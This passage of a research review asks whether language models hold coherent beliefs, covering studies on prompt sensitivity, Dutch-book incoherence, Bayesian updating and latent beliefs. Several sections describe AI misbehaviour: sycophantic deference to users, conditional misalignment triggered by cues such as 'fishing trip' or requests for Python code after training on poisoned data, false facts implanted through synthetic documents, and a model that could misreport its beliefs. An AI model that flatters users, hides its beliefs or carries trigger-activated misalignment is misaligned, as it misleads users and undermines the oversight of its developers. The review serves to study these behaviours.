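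The second question in this study adapted an FCI item about a ball moving in a circle on a string. The string breaks, and the model has to choose the ball's path from a picture. Models of every size correctly wrote that the ball would fly off along the tangent, but many then chose the wrong path. GPT-4.1-mini chose one wrong option in all 40 runs, and GPT-5-mini on its highest setting chose a different wrong option in 35. The models misread the picture, so we can learn little about their physics from these errors.

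### The same physics in new scenarios

In their slides *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics*, Reid and Galloway ask whether ChatGPT does well on the FCI only because it has seen the test. On the original questions, ChatGPT-4o scored 69% and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 86%. Reid and Galloway then wrote isomorphic versions of five questions that need no picture, including the one about the ball thrown straight up. A model's answers to these versions can't be explained by a misread picture or a memorised question, which are two of the usual explanations.

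Reid and Galloway conclude that newer versions generally do better and that AI is now almost flawless on basic introductory physics. They also found that a model's stated confidence was unreliable, sometimes reaching 99% for answers that were never correct. Five pairs of questions are too few to measure how consistent a model is across physics, and total scores can hide changes in individual answers. It would be more informative to report the share of pairs in which both answers use the same idea, as in Ranney's comparison of the pendulum and the trapeze artist.

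*Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (Liu, Murch and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of isomorphic problems, with 666 AI-written problems in 28 groups. One group includes a traveller dragging a backpack along a road and a dog pulling a sledge over ice, with different numbers in each problem. The researchers gave most of the groups to 17 openly available models and used 15 of these groups in exams at an American university, where more than 200 students each got one random version from a group.

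If models and students struggled with the same scenarios, they should have tended to get the same versions wrong. The correlation between their scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.59 across the 15 groups, with an average of about 0.2. It was above 0.3 in six groups and negative in four. This agreement is weak, but the data may understate it. About 240 students were spread over as many as 48 versions, so only 5 to 25 students answered each one and chance strongly affected their scores. The models' scores are also averages, combining small models that solved 16% of the numerical problems with large ones that solved 84%.

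The researchers looked at why Qwen3-32B failed in one group, where it did unusually badly on six of the 20 versions. Three of these six were also the hardest for students. In one of the three, a 250 kg boat moving at 3 m/s coasts for 5 m against a constant drag of 150 N, then runs into an elastic net, which stretches by 2 m and stops it. The boat starts with 1,125 J of energy and loses 750 J before it reaches the net. The water keeps slowing the boat while the net stretches, which takes another 300 J and leaves 75 J for the net. The model left out the drag over the last 2 m, so it calculated that the net absorbed 375 J and got a stiffness five times too high.

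The model seems to have missed that the water was still there. It used the conservation of energy correctly but got the scenario wrong. Students also found this version hard, but their scores don't show whether they made the same mistake. In another version, a ball hits an elastic band "nearing the middle" of a patch of mud 2 m long. The model overlooked the phrase and used the full 2 m.

Two other failures came from ambiguous wording. In one problem, a stunt performer fell 15 m onto a crash mat, but the height could be measured from the ground or from the top of the mat, so the problem had two reasonable answers. Students asked about this during the exam and the instructor explained it to the whole class, but the model did not receive that explanation. A researcher who saw only the model's wrong answer might mistakenly conclude that it could solve the same problem in one scenario but not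 in another.

### When Newton's laws are the wrong answer

Students often know Newton's laws but fall back on everyday ideas. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) in effect tested the reverse by asking models to reason in imaginary worlds where Newton's laws are false. In one world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so an object moves only while something pushes it, which is close to what many beginners believe about the real world. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, has new laws in four areas of physics.

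Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out each world's rules from everyday descriptions of what happens there, state the rules precisely and use them to make predictions. Each step was a new conversation that included the model's own earlier results. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. When Zhang asked them to check their work, they wrongly reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error.

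In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong. They would correctly predict that a quantity increases, for example, but often calculated the wrong amount because they replaced a rule they had worked out themselves with a memorised formula from real physics. The questions were new and the laws were invented, so memorised answers can't have helped. A multiple-choice test that asked only about directions would have missed nearly all of the models' errors, and the models would have seemed to apply the new laws consistently.

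## How much do a model's stated beliefs change with wording, context and pressure?

Zhang could mark every answer about the imaginary worlds because their laws determined what would happen. Researchers have no answer key for a moral dilemma or tomorrow's share prices, but they can ask a model the same question in two ways and compare the replies. If the replies differ, the cause may be chance. The second prompt may also have contained evidence that should change the answer, included an opinion that the model went along with, or cued a different idea. Only the last explanation would make the model resemble a student with knowledge in pieces.

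### New wordings and layouts

Early studies found that changing a prompt's format or wording could have very large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. One measured accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The other ran over 6.5 million test items on 20 models and found that paraphrases changed the models' ranking.

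Much of the measured sensitivity to wording came from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions from six standard tests, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and option labels but not the content. A common way to score multiple-choice tests ignores the model's written reply and compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the options. With this method, Gemma 2, a small model, scored between 25% and 90% on one set of science questions, depending on the template. When a second model read the replies and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation of the scores across templates was half a percentage point.

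An average can stay steady while individual answers change, as happened among the students in Montreal. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test in all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, they were right in some templates and wrong in others, and on the hardest science test this happened with 48% of the questions. The program always took the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The templates contained no evidence about the answer and no one's opinion of it, so these were framing effects. But if a model gives two options almost the same probability, any small disturbance can change its answer, so a framing effect on such a question doesn't show that the new wording cued a particular idea.

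Newer models are still sensitive to some rewordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing individual words and adding context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of openly available models, although padding the prompt had less effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that choices about what to protect were more stable, such as the choice between an unframed watercolour and a spaniel in a waterproof coat when rain starts to fall. The choices were robust across 262 matched pairs when another model rewrote the questions in natural English, but the paper warns that other rewordings might still have an effect. Perhaps a strong preference survives a new wording more easily than a calculation, which one misread word can spoil, as "comoving" did for GPT-5.2.

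### Surveys of values

Researchers often give models opinion surveys to find out whose values the models share. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale, such as "very important" to "not at all important", and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text.

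Changes in layout often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher could therefore match a model to one country with one layout and to a different country with another.

A model's answers also depend on the options it is given. In an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues, models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues report that that study's main findings did not hold up when models could also choose indifference. The FCI has the same drawback, because it limits answers to its printed options. Numerical scales can also distort answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B answered questions about retirement saving. Its answers bunched around a few values when it had to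 choose from multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, and spread out more smoothly when it could give any number in that range.

People's survey answers also depend on the wording and order of questions and on the interviewer, as *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) points out. But *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites one study in which models reacted to rewordings that don't affect people. In another, correcting for the order and labels of the options moved the models' answers towards an even spread across all of them. This suggests that much of what looked like opinion was a preference for certain positions or letters. Such a preference is neither chance nor deference. It isn't much like a p-prim either, because a habit of choosing option A can determine the answer to a question on any subject without involving an idea about how the world works, such as that more effort gives more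 result.

### Bets that lose for certain

Probabilities allow a stricter test, because the laws of probability connect the answers to different questions. If someone's stated probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can make a profit from them without knowing anything about the outcome. The bookmaker uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the person's own odds but together lose for certain. Suppose a model puts the chance that Ann will beat Bea at tennis at 60%, and in another conversation puts the chance that Bea will beat Ann at 50%. Someone who bets at these odds will:

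- pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if Ann wins and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if Bea wins, or £1.10 in total
- lose 10p if Ann wins, because only the first ticket pays £1
- lose 10p if Bea wins, because only the second ticket pays £1

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for Dutch books in 15 models' forecasts of share prices. For each of 100 pairs of a share and a date, they showed the model the share's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These four ranges and their combinations, such as "a small fall or a small rise", give 14 events. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate conversation.

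In one especially incoherent set of answers, the stated probabilities were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bookmaker can exploit the difference of 3.34 percentage points by making three bets of equal size, with a certain profit of about 1.1p for every £1 staked.

Andrews and Sarkar measure the incoherence of a model's probabilities by the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee per £1. A profit of 1p means that the whole set could be made coherent without moving any probability by more than one percentage point. The average profit ranged from 0.2p for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

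The researchers then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. A table showing how often past returns had fallen within each range made its answers more coherent, while a news headline about the company or a set of instructions for making the forecast made them less coherent. Some irrelevant notes from the user also increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user said they had no expertise but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

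Averaging the five passes helped only a little, and 95% of the model's answers were identical in all of them, so chance was not the main cause. The gut feeling might count as weak evidence, or the model might have deferred to it, but neither would justify incoherent answers. If the note pulls every answer towards 70%, for example, the model can rate both an event and its opposite as more likely. A phone battery isn't even weak evidence about shares. The model seems to have worked out each probability afresh from whatever was in the prompt, much as J put together an explanation of the toss from whatever the question made her notice.

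When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about future events. They tested three models on 30 sets of questions whose probabilities are linked by a rule. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with reviewers than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, they could do so for only 10% of the sets with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for one set in 30 with Gemma 4.

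Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation that all their conversations share. Coherent answers in one conversation don't show that the model had a single belief behind them from the start, because once it has given 40% for one event, it can calculate the next answer to fit, as could a student who can see her earlier answers.

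People's probability judgments are incoherent too. An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled people's mistakes. Students would probably fail many of these tests too, so a Dutch book alone can't show that a model's beliefs are more fragmentary than a person's.

When models actually place bets, the bets can also contradict their stated confidence. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) asked models how confident they were about questions from a prediction market, where people trade on future events, and then let them bet. If the market price implies a 60% chance and the model has just said 70%, it should bet that the event will happen. In many cases the models bet the other way.

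### How far should evidence move a belief?

Under Bayes' theorem, the odds of a claim after new evidence equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a claim starts at even odds and the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true, the new odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Researchers can therefore ask a model for its starting probability and the strength of the evidence, calculate the new probability, and compare it with the probability the model gives after it is shown the evidence.

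Filbry and colleagues tested how well models update their beliefs, using invented proteins so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each problem had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The models received all the probabilities they needed and had to update their beliefs about the protein's class after each result. Without reasoning, their answers diverged from Bayes' theorem after only a few experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

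Models without a reasoning stage sometimes update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports that models broadly followed the theorem when the evidence was a series of coin flips, and that their errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with the theorem, even before post-training.

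In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave almost exactly the result that Bayes' theorem requires, while others seemed to use a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than following the theorem did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' own estimates of how the world works are faulty, so an exact calculation carries the faults into the answer.

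An inconsistent update can therefore be a better one. But the same model can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on how someone asks it to use that evidence. The students who had mastered fractions also switched between methods, but their methods gave the same answer. In diSessa and Sherin's terms, these language models lacked the students' conceptual alignment.

### Evidence or deference?

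Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than the evidence warrants. In an extreme example, GPT-4.1-nano nearly always sided with the user about the rolling basketball. But the user had also offered an argument, so the model may have been responding to the argument, the person or both. Even an opinion without an argument can be evidence, because people often have reasons they don't mention.

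Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate these possibilities by changing who holds the opinion. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given country. Each question had one version with no opinion, one in which a named person believed a particular answer was right, and one in which the user did ("I believe"). If the model treats opinions only as evidence, the second and third versions should have about the same effect.

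Atwell and colleagues report average shifts in log-odds. The table converts each shift into the probability a model would state if it had started at 50%.

| Model | No opinion | Someone else believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Mistral (7B) | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 50% | 48% | 63% |
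| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 50% | 49% | 76% |

The total shifts are similar for GPT-4o-mini and the 3B version of Llama, but they seem to have different causes. About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's, so most of it could be a reasonable response to evidence. The Llama model moved towards the opinion only when it was the user's, which looks like deference. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, since Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who quotes only one person's view may be hinting at her own. The shifts in the middle column are not statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5, Phi-4 and the smallest Llama model.

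Deferring to a user sometimes brings a model's beliefs closer to what Bayes' theorem prescribes. If the model has moved too little in response to evidence, and the user believes what the evidence supports, agreeing with her corrects the error. Atwell and colleagues describe this as being right for the wrong reason. It would look like an improvement on a test that counted only correct answers, even though the same model would probably have followed the user in the wrong direction too.

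### Long arguments and long books

Stronger models also change their answers during longer exchanges. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to help with risky requests. They then had another model debate each one or try to persuade it, and asked the questions again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The researchers chose these topics because models often disagree on them, so the figures would probably be lower for less contested questions.

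Some details suggest that the models did not change their answers only because they were given good reasons. The persuading model used one of five approaches in each conversation. GPT-5 changed its answer in 72.7% of cases when the persuading model gave it information and in 64.4% when the persuader appealed to the views of prominent people. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 24.4% of cases with either approach. The gap was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet, at 27.2% and 15.1%, but it changed its answer slightly more often in response to an appeal to empathy than in response to information.

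Geng and colleagues also tested the models' behaviour, for example by letting them choose between software tools that served opposing positions. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour in 40.0% of cases, far more often than its stated belief. GPT-5 changed its behaviour less often than its stated belief (40.6%). With persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Lising made a similar point about what students say and do.

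Models can also change their stated beliefs when nobody is trying to persuade them. In another experiment, models answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control before and after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%. When the models looked for material themselves, Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. When they read conservative books, their answers generally shifted further as they read more.

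More pages usually contain more arguments, so a larger shift could be a reasonable response to more evidence. The amount of text alone could also make one position a more likely continuation, whatever its merits. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same argument many times, since repetition adds text but no evidence.

In a similar test in *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the context window. Its probabilities drifted in the early stages, even though the earlier answers added no new information about the world and so should not have moved them in any predictable direction. There was also no user to please, so this drift is a clearer sign than the reading experiment that text alone can change a stated belief.

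A model's belief can also shift because the conversation contains too little text to keep it steady. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model secretly chooses something and answers yes-or-no questions from a user trying to guess it. The model's choice shifted from turn to turn, whereas a person playing this game remembers what she chose. Unless the model writes its choice down, the conversation contains no record of it, and each new answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

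### Behaviour that returns with a cue

In most of these studies, researchers can only guess which part of the prompt caused a shift. They know much more when they have created the cue themselves through training. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure computer code may also begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. In AI research, a misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions. The term is unrelated to conceptual alignment.

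Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three ways of preventing this, one of which is to mix the bad examples with many harmless ones. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about making a quick buck raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%.

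The effect was stronger with computer code. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from no more than 2.1% to 31.2%. After a second method, further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, a similar prompt could also bring back misalignment.

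The third method adds a statement to the examples of bad behaviour that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as that cheating is allowed on this task. The trained models then behaved well in ordinary tests, but statements of a similar form could bring the bad behaviour back even if they meant the opposite. A model that responded only to a statement's meaning would not do this. The trained models seem to have recognised a familiar feature of the prompt, which is also how diSessa thinks a situation cues a p-prim.

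These results are the best evidence in this group for cueing. The researchers sampled each question 100 times, so a difference between 0% and 22% is not due to chance. A request for Python code doesn't call for bad behavior, and no user had expressed an opinion for the model to defer to. The researchers also chose their cues from the training data rather than after seeing the answers, which avoids the circularity that is a problem for explanations by p-prims.

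However, the cue brings out something much larger than a p-prim. The fish recipes taught the model only to put poison in food, yet a question about a fishing trip could produce other kinds of bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn "conditional personas", whole characters that appear only in some contexts. If so, a small change in the prompt can replace one broad pattern of answers with another, and each pattern may be fairly coherent. A student who switched between two complete theories of motion would also give answers that depended on the question, even though her ideas were not small.

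## When does one underlying belief explain a model's answers?

Answers can vary and still come from one belief. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease might put the chance at 60% one day and 65% the next, order a test both times and refuse to bet on the result. We would still say she has a belief about the patient, because that belief helps us predict what she does. On a philosophical view called interpretationism, all a system needs in order to have certain beliefs and desires is that we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

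In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment without taking a side on whether interpretationism is right. They tested whether a latent belief, a single hidden number inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the model's other answers.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

The experiment covered three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a model read the profile of a person from an American health survey and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. A few players in this game are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them. In the third, the model read about two versions of a social-science survey experiment and predicted whether the first version would produce a higher average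 result than the second.

Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely something, such as kidney disease, was. The model replied with a number, a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice of one of five probability ranges. The other 13 prompts asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of them left the decision entirely to the model, and the other 12 specified the stakes or the level of risk that should lead to a yes.

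Smolin and Wilder represent the latent belief about each case by a number z between 0 and 1. They assume that z affects each decision according to this formula:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model decides to screen the patient, and the logit of a probability p is its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each decision prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for all patients. Each patient has their own z, which is the same for all prompts. β must be positive, so a higher z always makes screening more likely.

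The formula is easier to use with odds, because the odds of screening are then e^α × (odds of disease)^β. Suppose that for one prompt e^α = 4 (so α is about 1.39) and β = 2. If the model's other answers about a patient suggest that z = 0.2, the odds of disease are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The odds of screening are then 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the model should decide to screen this patient 20% of the time. The table adds two more patients and a second prompt with the same switching point but a β of 8.

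| Latent belief z | Odds of disease | Chance of screening, β = 2 | Chance of screening, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.333 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 99.6% |

With a large β, the model screens almost all patients above the switching point and almost none below it. The strongest models came close to this pattern. In weaker models, the chance of a yes also rose with z, but gradually and with a lot of noise.

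Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases and made predictions for another. They inferred z for each new case from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently, such as a patient it would screen and one it would not, and checked whether the predictions ranked the two correctly. The share of pairs ranked correctly is called concordance, and guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weak ones.

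Adding a second hidden number for each case hardly improved the predictions. It should have helped if a model relied on one idea to assess a risk and an unrelated one to consider a bet. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure its latent belief.

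### Three versions of one decision

The 12 prompts with specified stakes or risks let Smolin and Wilder test for framing effects. They come in groups of three that should all lead to the same decision. If p is the probability of disease, one group works like this:

- **Threshold:** the prompt says to screen the patient if p is at least 1/3.
- **Bet:** the model can accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The average gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive if p is above 1/3.
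- **Costs:** failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. The average cost is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is cheaper if p is above 1/3.

The other groups replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

Smolin and Wilder worked out the value of z at which each model switched from no to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose results they plot, switched close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Qwen3-32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another version. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which isn't necessarily irrational. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

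A weak model that switches from no to yes at the wrong value of z may still answer yes more often as z rises. This helps explain how a model can score well on concordance, which depends only on the order of the answers, even if its probabilities allow a Dutch book.

For the most capable models, the formula also predicted kinds of decisions that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. After fitting it to thresholds and bets, they could predict decisions about costs, and after fitting it to two subjects, they could predict the third. These predictions were much less accurate for weak models.

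### The effect of earlier reasoning

The prompts asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Because this text varies from run to run, two conversations about the same patient can diverge. To measure the effect, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject. They then asked for a probability in five separate runs after each piece.

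About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came first. The prompts had not asked the models to commit to a number in their reasoning, so the later answers were not simply copies of an earlier one. Answers also predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces. But answers that followed different pieces usually still predicted each other somewhat, so the conversations had something in common besides the reasoning text. Neither model is among the strongest in the study, and the proportion could be different for those.

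Like J's account of the toss, a latent belief therefore seems to be partly produced by the conversation, so it is unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to the instance.

### What the sixteen prompts leave out

All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same facts. A simple checklist that turned age, weight and blood pressure into a risk score would also pass the test if it used the score sensibly in each decision. The result is still informative, because weak models were given the same facts and did much worse. But it shows only that a strong model's answers agree when the reply format and the stakes change.

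The dispute over knowledge in pieces is about what happens when the scenario changes. Suppose a student answers every question about a tossed ball by citing a fading upward force, and every question about a kicked football by citing gravity alone. Smolin and Wilder's method could predict her answers perfectly by giving the ball a high z and the football a low one, because it doesn't require the two values to be related. Their predictions across subjects don't solve this problem, because z still comes from the model's other answers about each experiment, even if a formula fitted to kidney disease and Werewolf may predict how the model turns z into decisions about survey experiments.

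Their study therefore doesn't meet diSessa and colleagues' contextuality requirement for claims of coherence. Researchers could adapt the method by letting z represent how strongly an instance relies on the idea that motion needs a force. They would infer z from questions about balls and use it to predict answers about boats and sledges. If the predictions failed, the model might still have a latent belief about each scenario but no general one about motion.

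### Do decisions match stated probabilities?

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent*, models often bet against their own stated confidence. This is a contradiction only if we assume that the model is trying to win the bet. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests that don't require researchers to know what a model is trying to achieve. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, which avoids a problem in studies of people, where asking someone for a probability can change what she decides next.

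The first test is whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only 20 of them. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the patients, those 20 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 80. If 10 of the 20 have it and only 20 of the 80 do, the decisions must reflect information missing from the stated probability.

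Yamin and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings. Each model judged 200 cases in each of four tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities did not. On average, using the decisions as well reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the others. A stronger model's stated probability is therefore a good but incomplete summary of what its decisions reflect.

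The second test is whether a model becomes more likely to diagnose a condition as its stated probability rises. The decisions clearly followed this pattern in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly contradicted it in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The evidence for the other six was weaker.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's stated probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, if half of the patients with a certain profile are over 60, the chance of disease for the whole group should be halfway between the chances for the older and younger patients. The models broke rules like this far more than an ordinary statistical program did. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do better on this test. So a stated probability can predict a model's next decision well and still conflict with the model's other probabilities.

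Passing the first two tests shows only that a fairly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same decisions. Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated model could pass them while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Beliefs that researchers put in

Researchers can more directly test whether a model's belief carries over to new situations if they put the belief in the model themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

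Researchers compared three ways to get a model to accept a false fact. The first was to put the false fact into a persuasive prompt. The second was to edit the weights that seem to store the true fact. The third was to train the model on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the false fact as true, along with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F). Slocum and colleagues asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. When the prompt or the documents supplied the false facts, the model generally used them to answer indirect questions like these, but it often didn't use the most absurd ones in practical tasks. The false law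 of gravity affected some estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Editing the weights did not produce such wide effects.

The researchers challenged the model in two ways. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue against the false fact for four rounds. With the prompt alone, the model often gave the fact up. After training on the documents, it usually kept the fact and sometimes tried to convince the other model.

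A fact in the prompt can therefore affect a wide range of answers, and the model can still abandon it when challenged. In diSessa's terms, it resembles an idea with a high cuing priority and a low reliability priority, like J's first answer about the pulley. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the benefits of both methods by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt supplies. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave in to repeated objections more than models that had learned a single fact from 10,000 documents.

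Even training on documents did not always produce a belief that held in every context. The model that had learned the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. With the same weights, the model relied on incompatible laws of gravity depending on the task. Students' answers change in a similar way when their epistemological framing changes. But the cause may be specific to this experiment, because the new documents contradicted the correct physics in the original training text.

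There are also reasons to be cautious about the successes. The documents described a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its consequences, so some indirect questions may have been about things the model had already read. The researchers also left out answers too ambiguous to classify, which could make the remaining answers look more consistent.

Models that researchers have altered may also be less coherent than ordinary ones. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times. Models with extra training on a narrow task often did, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. The questions were chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The models trained on poisoned fish recipes and insecure code may therefore depend on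 cues partly as a side effect of narrow training. However, the study only repeated questions, so it doesn't show whether leading models stay consistent in new scenarios.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

A model might also have a consistent set of preferences behind its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The study gives each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. This works only if the choices roughly fit a single ranking. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can fit all three choices.

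The study found that such a ranking fitted the choices of larger models better, and concluded that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems". This resembles Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models are easier to describe with a single latent belief. But each outcome has one utility, which has to explain the model's choices between that outcome and many others, so the ranking connects more of the model's answers than a separate z for each patient does.

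Khan and colleagues object that the models had no option to express indifference. A model that has to choose will produce an answer even if it has no preference, so a small but steady habit can look like a value. For example, if a model always chose the option with the larger number in it, it would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its choices would fit a ranking perfectly, but it would be strange to call that ranking its values.

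The objection is not decisive, because post-training may teach models to avoid taking sides. Such a model might say it was indifferent whenever it could, even if its other behaviour showed a clear preference. A better test would be whether the ranking predicts what the model does in a longer task, where nobody asks it to compare two outcomes. Geng and colleagues found that a model's behaviour and its stated beliefs can shift by different amounts, so we can't assume the prediction would succeed.

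### Does training on reasons carry over?

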